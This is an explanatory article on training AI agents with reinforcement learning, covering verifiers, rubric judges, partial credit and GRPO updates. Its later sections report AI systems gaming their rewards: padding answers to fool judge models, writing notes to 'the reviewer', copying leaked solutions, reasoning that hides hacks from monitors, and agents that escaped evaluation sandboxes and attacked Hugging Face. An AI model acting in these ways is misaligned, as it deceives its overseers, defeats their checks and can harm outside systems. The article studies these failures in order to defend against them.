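Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge. It reads the task, the whole trajectory and the patch, and predicts YES or NO. Its score is $P(\text{YES})/(P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO}))$, so ties are rare. Used alone, the judge reached 42.8%. Given only the patch, it reached 37.6%, which shows that it relies heavily on the rest of the record. That record includes the agent's opinion of its own work, and in one failed attempt, the passages the judge paid most attention to included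 the agent's statement that the fix worked.

The hybrid verifier adds the two scores for patch $k$, but only if the judge places the patch among its top $n$:

$$s_k = \begin{cases} s_k^{\text{tests}} + s_k^{\text{judge}} & \text{if } s_k^{\text{judge}} \text{ is among the top } n \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test score is a whole number and the judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so the judge's score determines the shortlist and then only breaks ties. If two shortlisted patches pass eight tests each, the one with the higher judge score wins, but a shortlisted patch that passes nine ranks above both. The hybrid reached 51.0%, or 49.8% without the shortlist. Combining two mediocre verifiers produced a large gain, which makes sense because they fail for different reasons. But Jain and colleagues used the hybrid to choose among finished attempts, when the agent could no longer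 adapt to it. As a training reward, it would also reinforce any confident announcement that happened to sway the judge.

A judge that gives only an overall verdict has this weakness, with no tests to limit it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that the most serious error such a judge makes is passing a failed attempt because the agent described it well, and that a high overall rate of agreement can hide this error.

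### Three refund attempts, scored by hand

Suppose the agent makes three attempts at the kettle case. In attempt A, it refunds €40 to the right card and tells the customer so. In attempt B, it makes the same refund but tells her to expect €65, the price of the whole order. In attempt C, it apologises warmly, promises her €40 and ends the conversation without calling the refund tool.

The builder checks three conditions: the database contains the right refund, the messages contain the right amount, and the tone is polite. The product of the conditions is 1 only if all three hold. The weighted sum uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

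| Attempt | Right refund | Right amount stated | Polite | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B: right refund, wrong information | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C: polite, no refund | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Many update methods compare each reward with the average for the same task. With the product, the average is 0.33, so A is 0.67 above it and B and C are both 0.33 below. The update therefore discourages B's correct refund as strongly as C's empty promise. With the weighted sum, A is 0.27 above the average, B 0.03 below and C 0.23 below, which is closer to how a shop manager would rank them. If only B and C had occurred, the model would have learned nothing under the product, because their rewards would have been equal. Under the weighted sum, the update would still have favoured B.

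The weighted sum has a serious flaw, though. Early in training, perhaps no attempt issues a refund. Some attempts promise €40 anyway and score 0.5, while others politely admit that they couldn't complete the refund and score 0.2. Training would then teach the agent to make false promises. The product avoids this by scoring both kinds of attempt 0, so the agent learns nothing from them.

A builder can avoid the problem by making credit for the conversation depend on the refund. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the three conditions in the order of the table, the reward becomes

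$$r = c_1\,(0.5 + 0.3\,c_2 + 0.2\,c_3)$$

Now A scores 1, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0. This looks like the best of the three rules for training the refund agent, while the plain product is still sensible for the final evaluation. But this rule still gives no guidance until some attempt issues a refund.

### When nearly every attempt scores the same

All three rules produce outcome rewards, a single number for the whole attempt. Such a reward is sparse if most attempts get the same number. Take a 0-or-1 reward and a group of $G$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success. The probability that all of them succeed or all of them fail is

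$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

and in either case an update that compares attempts with their average has nothing to work with. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the example of eight attempts with a 10% chance of success each, where 43% of groups are wasted.

Long tasks make this worse because $p$ shrinks with every step. An agent with 95% accuracy per step has about an 8% chance of completing fifty steps, so 53% of its groups of eight are useless. At 90% accuracy per step, 96% are useless. More attempts per task would help, but computing time would grow in proportion, and the agent most needs to practise the tasks that waste the most of it.

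Bansal and colleagues measured how much a finer reward helps. Their model rewrites a search query, and a separate, fixed search system looks for documents that contain the answer. When the reward was 1 for finding such a document near the top of the results and 0 otherwise, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward. A graded reward, based on how many such documents appeared and how high they ranked, raised this to 41.4%. Only 18% of groups scored zero throughout, so if the two figures describe comparable samples, roughly three quarters of the groups must have succeeded every time. Most groups with no difference in reward would then have come from questions that were too easy, although the team presents the problem mainly as one of hard tasks. A graded reward also helps with easy questions, because it can distinguish between successful attempts of different quality.

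Partial credit can also reward progress towards a result. In the refund shop, the agent might earn 0.1 for finding the right order and another 0.1 for asking the customer to confirm. A score given for a particular step is called a process reward. *ARCO* (2026) traces process reward models, which score every step, back to models that checked steps in mathematics. It describes a single signal of success or failure as too coarse to identify which steps mattered. *TRCA* (2026) has a language model write step-level criteria before training begins. These criteria give positive credit for an action that reveals a relevant fact and negative credit for one that the environment cannot execute. This saves a good deal of computing because no judge model has to run during training.

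Builders can also add up the partial credit and award it once, at the end. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) lists subgoals from a written workflow, such as checking the logs and verifying the database before rolling back a change, along with behaviours that the task forbids. A judge then scores the attempt against this list. Both forms of partial credit favour the builder's idea of how to do the task, so an agent that finds the order by another legitimate route may lose points. If the steps earn too much credit, the agent may also have little reason to finish.

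### Partial credit from print statements

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) had to solve this second problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. Their agent receives a task from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and writes a short plan and a Python program. The program must load the data, train a model and save predictions for examples whose answers it has not seen. A grader then scores the predictions. With this score alone, a program that does everything else right but saves the predictions in the wrong place earns no more than one that crashes while loading the data.

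A frozen copy of the original model therefore inserts up to seven print statements into each program. Each is placed after the operation it reports, with messages such as "imported packages", "loaded data", "trained model" and "predicted test labels". A text search of the program's output finds which ones ran. A complete failure scores −10, and each line found adds 0.1. If the program produces a valid submission, the grader's score, usually between −1 and 1, replaces this total.

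A program that crashes just after loading the data gets −9.8, and one that does everything except save its predictions correctly gets at most −9.3. These steps are large enough to rank failures, but together they add up to far less than the reward for a valid submission. Freezing the copy that inserts the statements also matters, because a model in training could learn to print "trained model" without training anything.

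Yang and colleagues found that the best programs were 22% better with print statements than without. Average scores also rose faster in the three tasks for which they plot them, and fewer training runs ended without a valid program. In their training system, programs that finish quickly return more samples per hour, so the model drifts towards fast, mediocre solutions. They cancelled this bias by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which improved the best results by 3.9%. They also asked the model to improve an earlier program in half of its attempts, instead of always starting afresh, which brought an 8% improvement.

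With all these changes, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks. Each run took one to three days on eight GPUs. They compared the results with those of much larger models that were only prompted, in a harness called AIDE that searches through many candidate programs. The table gives average scores over three runs, and "best other" is the better of Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which had 100 hours per task.

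| Task | Better | Qwen 3B, prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Best other, prompted | Qwen 3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults in comments | Higher | 0.870 | None valid | None valid | **0.895** |
| Essay scoring | Higher | 0.331 | **0.794** | 0.777 | 0.746 |
| Requests for free pizza | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.638 | **0.663** |
| Phrases that carry a tweet's sentiment | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.283 | **0.596** |
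| Tabular data, May 2022 | Higher | 0.787 | 0.743 | **0.939** | 0.913 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | Higher | 0.827 | 0.645 | **0.957** | 0.951 |
| Matching patent phrases | Higher | 0.065 | **0.805** | 0.588 | 0.527 |
| Plant disease | Higher | 0.628 | **0.990** | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Leaf classification | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.846 | **0.124** |
| Transparent conductors | Lower | 0.178 | 0.083 | 0.072 | **0.059** |
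| Author identification | Lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.487 | **0.404** |
| Chatbot preferences | Lower | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.269 | **1.081** |

Yang and colleagues report that the small trained model had the best result on 8 of the 12 tasks and beat Claude by 22% on average. The scores show that it beat Claude on 8 tasks where Claude made a valid submission, but it had the best result overall on only 7. The average mixes different kinds of score, and leaf classification alone contributes about 6 of the 22 points.

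The comparison also favours the trained model in some ways. The researchers chose tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B could already produce a correctly formatted submission. The trained model's result is the best of 128 programs according to the benchmark's grader, which had also supplied the reward during training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a model from 2024. The more convincing comparison is between the first and last columns of scores, which show the same small model improving on all 12 tasks, often by a wide margin. Training of this kind can therefore make a small model much better at a task it practises, but these results don't show whether it would beat a strong current model.

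### Work that no program can check

A refund leaves a correct or incorrect entry in a database. A report on why customers return kettles has no such entry, and someone has to judge whether it is any good. Since 2025, much of the work on such tasks has used rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), each question has its own criteria with weights $w_j$. A judge model sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and to 0 otherwise, and the reward is

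$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With one criterion that a program can check, this is the ordinary 0-or-1 reward.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For a question about a patient with severely acidic blood, one essential criterion was that the response recommend a particular first dose of sodium bicarbonate. A less important one was that it explain why doctors begin with only a partial correction. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using either the weighted sum above or a single grade from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. The single grade worked better overall. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test,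 compared with a judge that graded without a rubric.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
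| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors' own, but only when the model had a good answer to start from. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric beat grading against a reference answer by 0.3 points, a difference they describe as significant. A builder who already has reference answers would gain about 4 points from turning them into rubrics, which is useful but much less dramatic than 31%.

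Gunjal and colleagues tested how well such judges agree with experts. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, edited them to make worse versions, and checked whether judges graded the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved the accuracy of every judge they tried, and small judges improved the most. However, deliberately damaged answers may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes in training.

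*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurately models judge individual criteria. The three frontier models in its reference panel reached a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 against human graders, who agree with one another about as well. Macro-F1 is given here out of 100 and weights met and unmet criteria equally. The researchers then compared cheaper judges with the panel's majority verdict.

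| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weaker judges err mostly by giving too much credit. In science, 19.8% of all GPT-4o-mini's judgements gave credit where the panel gave none, and only 4.4% withheld credit that the panel gave. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the training reward and to grade their models on HealthBench, so some of the 31% gain could come from the model learning what this judge wrongly accepts, which would be another case of a model exploiting its verifier. The gain on the multiple-choice test does not have this weakness, but it is much smaller.

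Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that the trained model's scores varied substantially when only the judge changed. Averaging several judges did no better than using the best one, but it helped to give confident judges more weight and to leave out attempts on which the judges strongly disagreed. This suggests that some attempts are better left unscored.

Expert time is often the main constraint. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade about 100 query rewrites and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the searcher's intent and adding specific terms, and checked the resulting judge against expert labels before training. They blended the rubric score with the graded search reward described above. The share of questions with an answer among the top three documents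 was 68.0% after training with the 0-or-1 reward, 71.9% with the graded search reward and 74.0% with the rubric added.

Leaving the user's question unchanged also gave 71.9%. Bansal and colleagues conclude from this that a finer reward is not enough without expert criteria. They are right in that rewriting was worthwhile only with the rubric, but about two thirds of the improvement over the 0-or-1 reward came from the finer search score. The experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it does not show that 100 expert judgements are enough in finance.

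Most of these experiments concern single answers, and Gunjal and colleagues leave tool use to future work. Others have since begun to apply rubrics to agents. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a weighted average of criteria to score a research agent's final answer after many turns of searching. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has GPT-5 write one rubric per tool-use task before training, and reports that small judges with these rubrics gave a better learning signal than frontier judges with generic instructions. Rubrics can also be combined with program checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which using program checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. A refund shop could use the database check to decide whether the refund is right and a rubric to score how the agent explained it.

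### Judging production records in hindsight

To write a rubric, someone has to know in advance what good work looks like. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the training company Prime Intellect, uses refunds as an example of a task where this is difficult, because a completed payment doesn't show whether the agent handled the customer well. He starts his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) from the observation that people can often recognise good or bad work after an agent has done it, even when they could not have written the rule beforehand.

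Brown proposes starting from production logs, which record what real users asked and what the agent did. The logs are ungraded, but they show which requests occur and where the agent struggles. A judge model then assesses the agent's actions in each record, and experts review the most important questions, such as whether a behaviour is acceptable at all. The failures become new training tasks, and the judgements help refine the rewards. Brown also recommends short training runs to test the reward, because some flaws appear only once a model starts optimising against it.

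Later events can give the judge evidence that no verifier had when the conversation ended. In the refund shop, the record might show that the customer from attempt B wrote again two days later to ask where the other €25 was. A builder could turn that complaint into a criterion that the agent must state the right amount. But the record shows only what followed from the action the agent took. If the agent offered store credit and the customer never wrote back, the judge cannot tell from the log whether she was satisfied or gave up.

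Brown's company builds tools for the methods he describes, and he offers them more as a direction than as a tested recipe. Anyone trying them should first check the judge on records whose outcome is known. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* also uses a small set of such records to rewrite the judge's rubric, while keeping the judge model fixed. Its hypothesis is that criteria derived from true outcomes will make the judge less likely to credit a failed attempt because the account of it is fluent. For the refund desk, a few hundred old conversations matched with payment records would be enough to start checking the judge.

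## How agents exploit rewards and how builders respond

The refund shop's verifier checks the stated amount by searching the agent's messages for "40", so it misses a correct answer of "forty euros". In a few attempts, the model happens to list every price in the order instead: €40 for the kettle, €25 for the toaster and €65 in total. The search succeeds on such a list whichever item the customer is returning, but she still doesn't know how much she will get back. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the builder wanted.

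Training will make the price list more common. Suppose every attempt politely issues the right refund. Under the rule that makes all credit depend on the refund, an attempt earns 1 if its message passes the search and 0.7 if it fails. If honest messages pass 80% of the time, they earn 0.94 on average, while price lists always earn 1. In a simplified model of training, each update changes the odds of a price list as follows:

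$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}\;e^{\eta\,(1-0.94)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the share of attempts with a price list after $t$ updates, and $\eta$ sets the size of each update. With $\eta = 1$ and a starting share of 1 in 1,000, half of all attempts include a price list after about 115 updates, and 99% do after about 192. The formula has no term for what the builder intended. Halving the gap in reward would double the time, but nearly all attempts would still end up with a price list.

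The model first has to find the exploit by chance. If 1 in 1,000 attempts produces a price list, a batch of 1,024 attempts has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and five batches have a 99% chance. More elaborate exploits are rarer, but capable models find more of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes most reward hacks as simple shortcuts but says they have grown more complex as models improved. Barber and Denain interviewed environment builders and found that reward hacking was a top concern, though they write that models have become better at avoiding it over the past year. Both accounts can be true if models now take fewer crude shortcuts but find more of the difficult ones.

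### Faulty checks, leaked answers and model judges

The price list works because of a fault in the verifier, which checks for something that usually accompanies a good answer. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists similar cases from established benchmarks. For example, the checks in KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, had loopholes. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents replaced parts of a running program.

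An agent can exploit an environment that leaks the answer even if the verifier is flawless. Many coding tasks start from a real project as it was just before somebody fixed a bug. If the agent's copy includes the project's later history, the agent can look up the fix and submit it. The patch passes every test because it is correct, but the agent has practised looking up answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* lists exploits of this history on SWE-bench, and a researcher told Barber and Denain that models may do the same in training if the builder prepares the project carelessly. The builder has to delete the later history, because a stricter test would still accept the correct patch.

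Some leaks are much harder to anticipate. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent used a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it had questioned whether this was allowed.

Training can also teach an agent to fool a model judge. In early training experiments with *ARE*, Meta's simulation platform, researchers used the platform's own verifier as the reward. For search tasks, the verifier expected only one action, the final answer, and a language model judged part of it. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information. This overwhelmed the judge, which passed the answers. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the answer's style, the same for every task.

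A judge's accuracy on a fixed sample offers limited protection against exploitation, because training produces more and more of the answers that the judge wrongly rewards. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied one such judge, a small model that was trained to verify mathematical answers and did well in static tests. For about 450 training iterations, its rewards stayed close to those GPT-4o gave the same answers, but then the two diverged. The answers got much worse by GPT-4o's measure, and training eventually collapsed.

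A stronger judge helps a good deal, but a sizeable part of the apparent progress is still false. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of frontier models check the rubric criteria that a judge newly credited during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of these new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. The share did not rise over time.

The clearest case of a model tailoring its output to please a judge comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, a model in training began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some of its training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but it wrote these notes on other tasks too. It also added many disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty.

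### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, agents escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and return a secret string, called a flag, as proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

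METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on another company. They seem to have wanted to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal answer keys. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so they could have got the score they were after without the attack.

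OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver, but it also describes agents that kept working on Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. METR's reading explains that persistence better, but it is based on a limited investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and because the records were so long, they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

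Impossible tasks were part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. METR likewise found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat usually had an unsolvable task. The refund shop had the same problem on a small scale when a broken tool blocked the kettle task and only a wrong action could score.

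Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training reinforced this behaviour. METR did not examine the training, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's reading of its own records. A rise in cheating before an incident also doesn't prove that it caused the incident.

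### Whether hacking spreads beyond the training tasks

A more direct way to find out is to deliberately let a model learn to hack, then test it in other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They showed a model how to pass coding tests without solving the problem, either by describing the hacks in the prompt or by training it further on synthetic documents about them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked, taken from Anthropic's production training.

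After the model learned to hack, it also behaved badly on unrelated tests, including some where it could disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. Training on the documents alone had not produced this effect, which suggests that the hacking caused it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the hack is allowed.

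In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and public coding problems. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

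The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, and a second training run of the same model did so in 39%. The first run averaged 12.8% over six tests, but only about 2.4% over the five tests other than framing. Control models, which had the same training with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour in this case. In the larger model of each family, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, unlike in Anthropic's study. The replication therefore strongly supports the finding that models learn to hack when hacking is rewarded, but only partly supports the finding that hacking leads to wider misbehaviour.

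In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger experiment in which it trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier training runs or reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence that training causes misbehavior than OpenAI's rising rates of cheating. But the share of hackable environments was far higher than in an ordinary training run, and another language model simulated every tool the agent used. The trained model also appeared well behaved when there was no clear sign of a grader, which makes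 such a model hard to catch with ordinary tests.

### Attacking the grader before the agent does

The most obvious response is for builders to try to break their own verifiers before training. For each scenario in their phone benchmark, Froger and colleagues start from actions they know to be correct and alter them. Some changes keep the solution correct and others spoil it, and the verifier should accept the former and reject the latter. In the refund shop, a message that says "forty euros" should pass and one that lists all the prices should fail. The search for "40" rejects the first and accepts the second, so this test would reveal the fault.

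This approach finds only the faults that someone thinks of. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* lets agents search for more. Whenever an agent earns a reward by an exploit, the procedure repairs the verifier and then checks that legitimate solutions still pass. Without this check, a repair could block exploits by rejecting everything. The researchers test the repaired verifier against stronger agents that took no part in the process. Builders told Barber and Denain that graders need many rounds of such work.

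It is also hard to measure how often agents hack, because the judge that counts hacks can miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants hacks in environments so that a program can detect their use with certainty, and applies this method to a set of text games. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use a planted hack, but an agent that ignores it may still use another that nobody planted.

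Builders of coding tasks commonly hide the tests. The agent sees the bug report but not the tests that will score its patch, so it can't write code that recognises them. This should stop the simplest hacks, but published measurements of the benefit seem scarce. Agents may still try to guess how they are scored. In the July incident, they had no access to OpenAI's scorer and put enormous effort into guessing how it worked.

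### Isolation and a safe way out

Builders can close leaks by isolating the agent. The refund agent, for example, would work in a copy of the shop that has no access to the internet, other attempts or the verifier's files. One barrier may not be enough. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of each evaluation environment, and a third party's mistake left one environment open to the internet. OpenAI had a tested sandbox, but its agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that installs software packages.

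Isolation also doesn't remove an agent's reason to look for a way out. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it. OpenAI is expanding graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the refund shop, such a grader would credit an agent that reports the broken refund tool and hands the case to a person. The grader has to give this credit only when the tool is actually broken, or the agent will learn to report faults to avoid difficult cases.

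### Reading what the agents do

Builders can also read the trajectories. By spring 2026, Anthropic was running automated reviews of all its environments before and during training, but it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor before testing it on the same incident. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it watches, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era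 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. Most developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward calculation, because a model penalized for mentioning a hack may learn to hack without mentioning it. This is easy to get wrong. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the reasoning, traced the problem to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards.

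A model's reasoning can be dishonest even when the grader ignores its content. Golechha and colleagues rewarded models only for formatting their reasoning correctly and passing the tests. In some runs they added a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. The models in those runs learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. One plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's honest style, while the reward changed the code. A builder who relies on the reasoning should therefore check it against the agent's actions.

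### Changing the instructions

Prohibiting hacks in the prompt is easy, but in the replication it did not stop the models from learning hacks that earned reward. Instructions seem to help more once training is over. When OpenAI ran its models with the harness and system prompt of its public product, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the instructions.

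The third remedy in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues is inoculation prompting, in which the builder tells the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it no longer learns to do so against instructions, and in that study the wider misbehaviour did not follow. For the refund agent, this would be a poor substitute for repairing the search, since customers would still receive price lists. It makes more sense as an extra safeguard against faults that nobody has found.

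### The pauses of 2026

When other measures are not enough, a laboratory can stop or reverse training. After finding the notes to "the reviewer", Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. It resumed from a version that had not yet learned the habit and changed the environments that had caused it. Going back like this is possible only if someone notices the problem early and the laboratory has kept an older copy of the weights.

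In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the underlying software. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and restored them only after repairs. In the summer, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of those higher-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

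OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. One reason was reward hacking, and another was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of skill in cyberattacks.

Anthropic suspects that its work on environments in the spring prevented worse incidents. Its experiment with the 80 hackable environments makes this plausible, but nobody can compare the models it released with the ones it would have trained without the freeze. The work also missed serious problems. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that gives the agent a misconfigured cybersecurity task with no permitted solution.

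## Updating the model from long attempts

The verifier gives each of the refund agent's attempts one score, but each attempt contains several thousand tokens that might have contributed to it. The update code then has to select which of those tokens to make more likely.

### One training step

Suppose a training step uses 128 refund cases, and the model attempts each one eight times from the same starting state. Once the verifier has scored all 1,024 attempts, the update code turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an attempt went than expected. It changes the weights so that actions with positive advantages become more likely, then sends the new weights to the machines that run the attempts. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on the computing side of this training, describes the same cycle for agents in general.

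The groups of eight come from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wolfe calls the most common choice for such training. In the version that Li and colleagues give, attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts score 1 and six score 0, then $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.433$. Each success gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

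| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update therefore strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. When none or all of the 8 attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, so these are the wasted groups that sparse rewards produce.

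Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the size of a partial reward matters only when a group contains at least three different scores. Suppose all eight attempts refund the kettle, but one writes "forty euros" and gets 0.7 where the others get 1. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if the agent had refunded nothing. For three attempts with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the advantages are +1.03, +0.32 and −1.35, so the update still encourages the attempt with the right refund and the wrong explanation.

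The update moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which an action becomes more likely, and the advantage sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, has the same form but uses the raw return, the sum of rewards still to come. The GRPO formula in the survey by Li and colleagues also divides each attempt's sum by its length in tokens. A token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is then penalized a tenth as much as one in a failed attempt of 1,000, so training discourages long failures less. A later variant, DAPO, avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in all the group's attempts.

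### Small updates and exact records

Developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, and by the later ones the model is no longer the model that made the attempts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, limits how much any one token can contribute to this drift, and GRPO has adopted the same limit. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the attempt was made. The update code maximises

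$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the two limits. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an action that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the code gains nothing more from it once the probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. But if other changes have raised a bad action to 0.15, the smaller of the two terms is the unclipped one, so the update can still bring it down. DAPO sets the two limits separately. A higher upper limit mainly helps unlikely actions, since one with a probability of 0.001 could otherwise rise only to 0.0012 before clipping removed the incentive.

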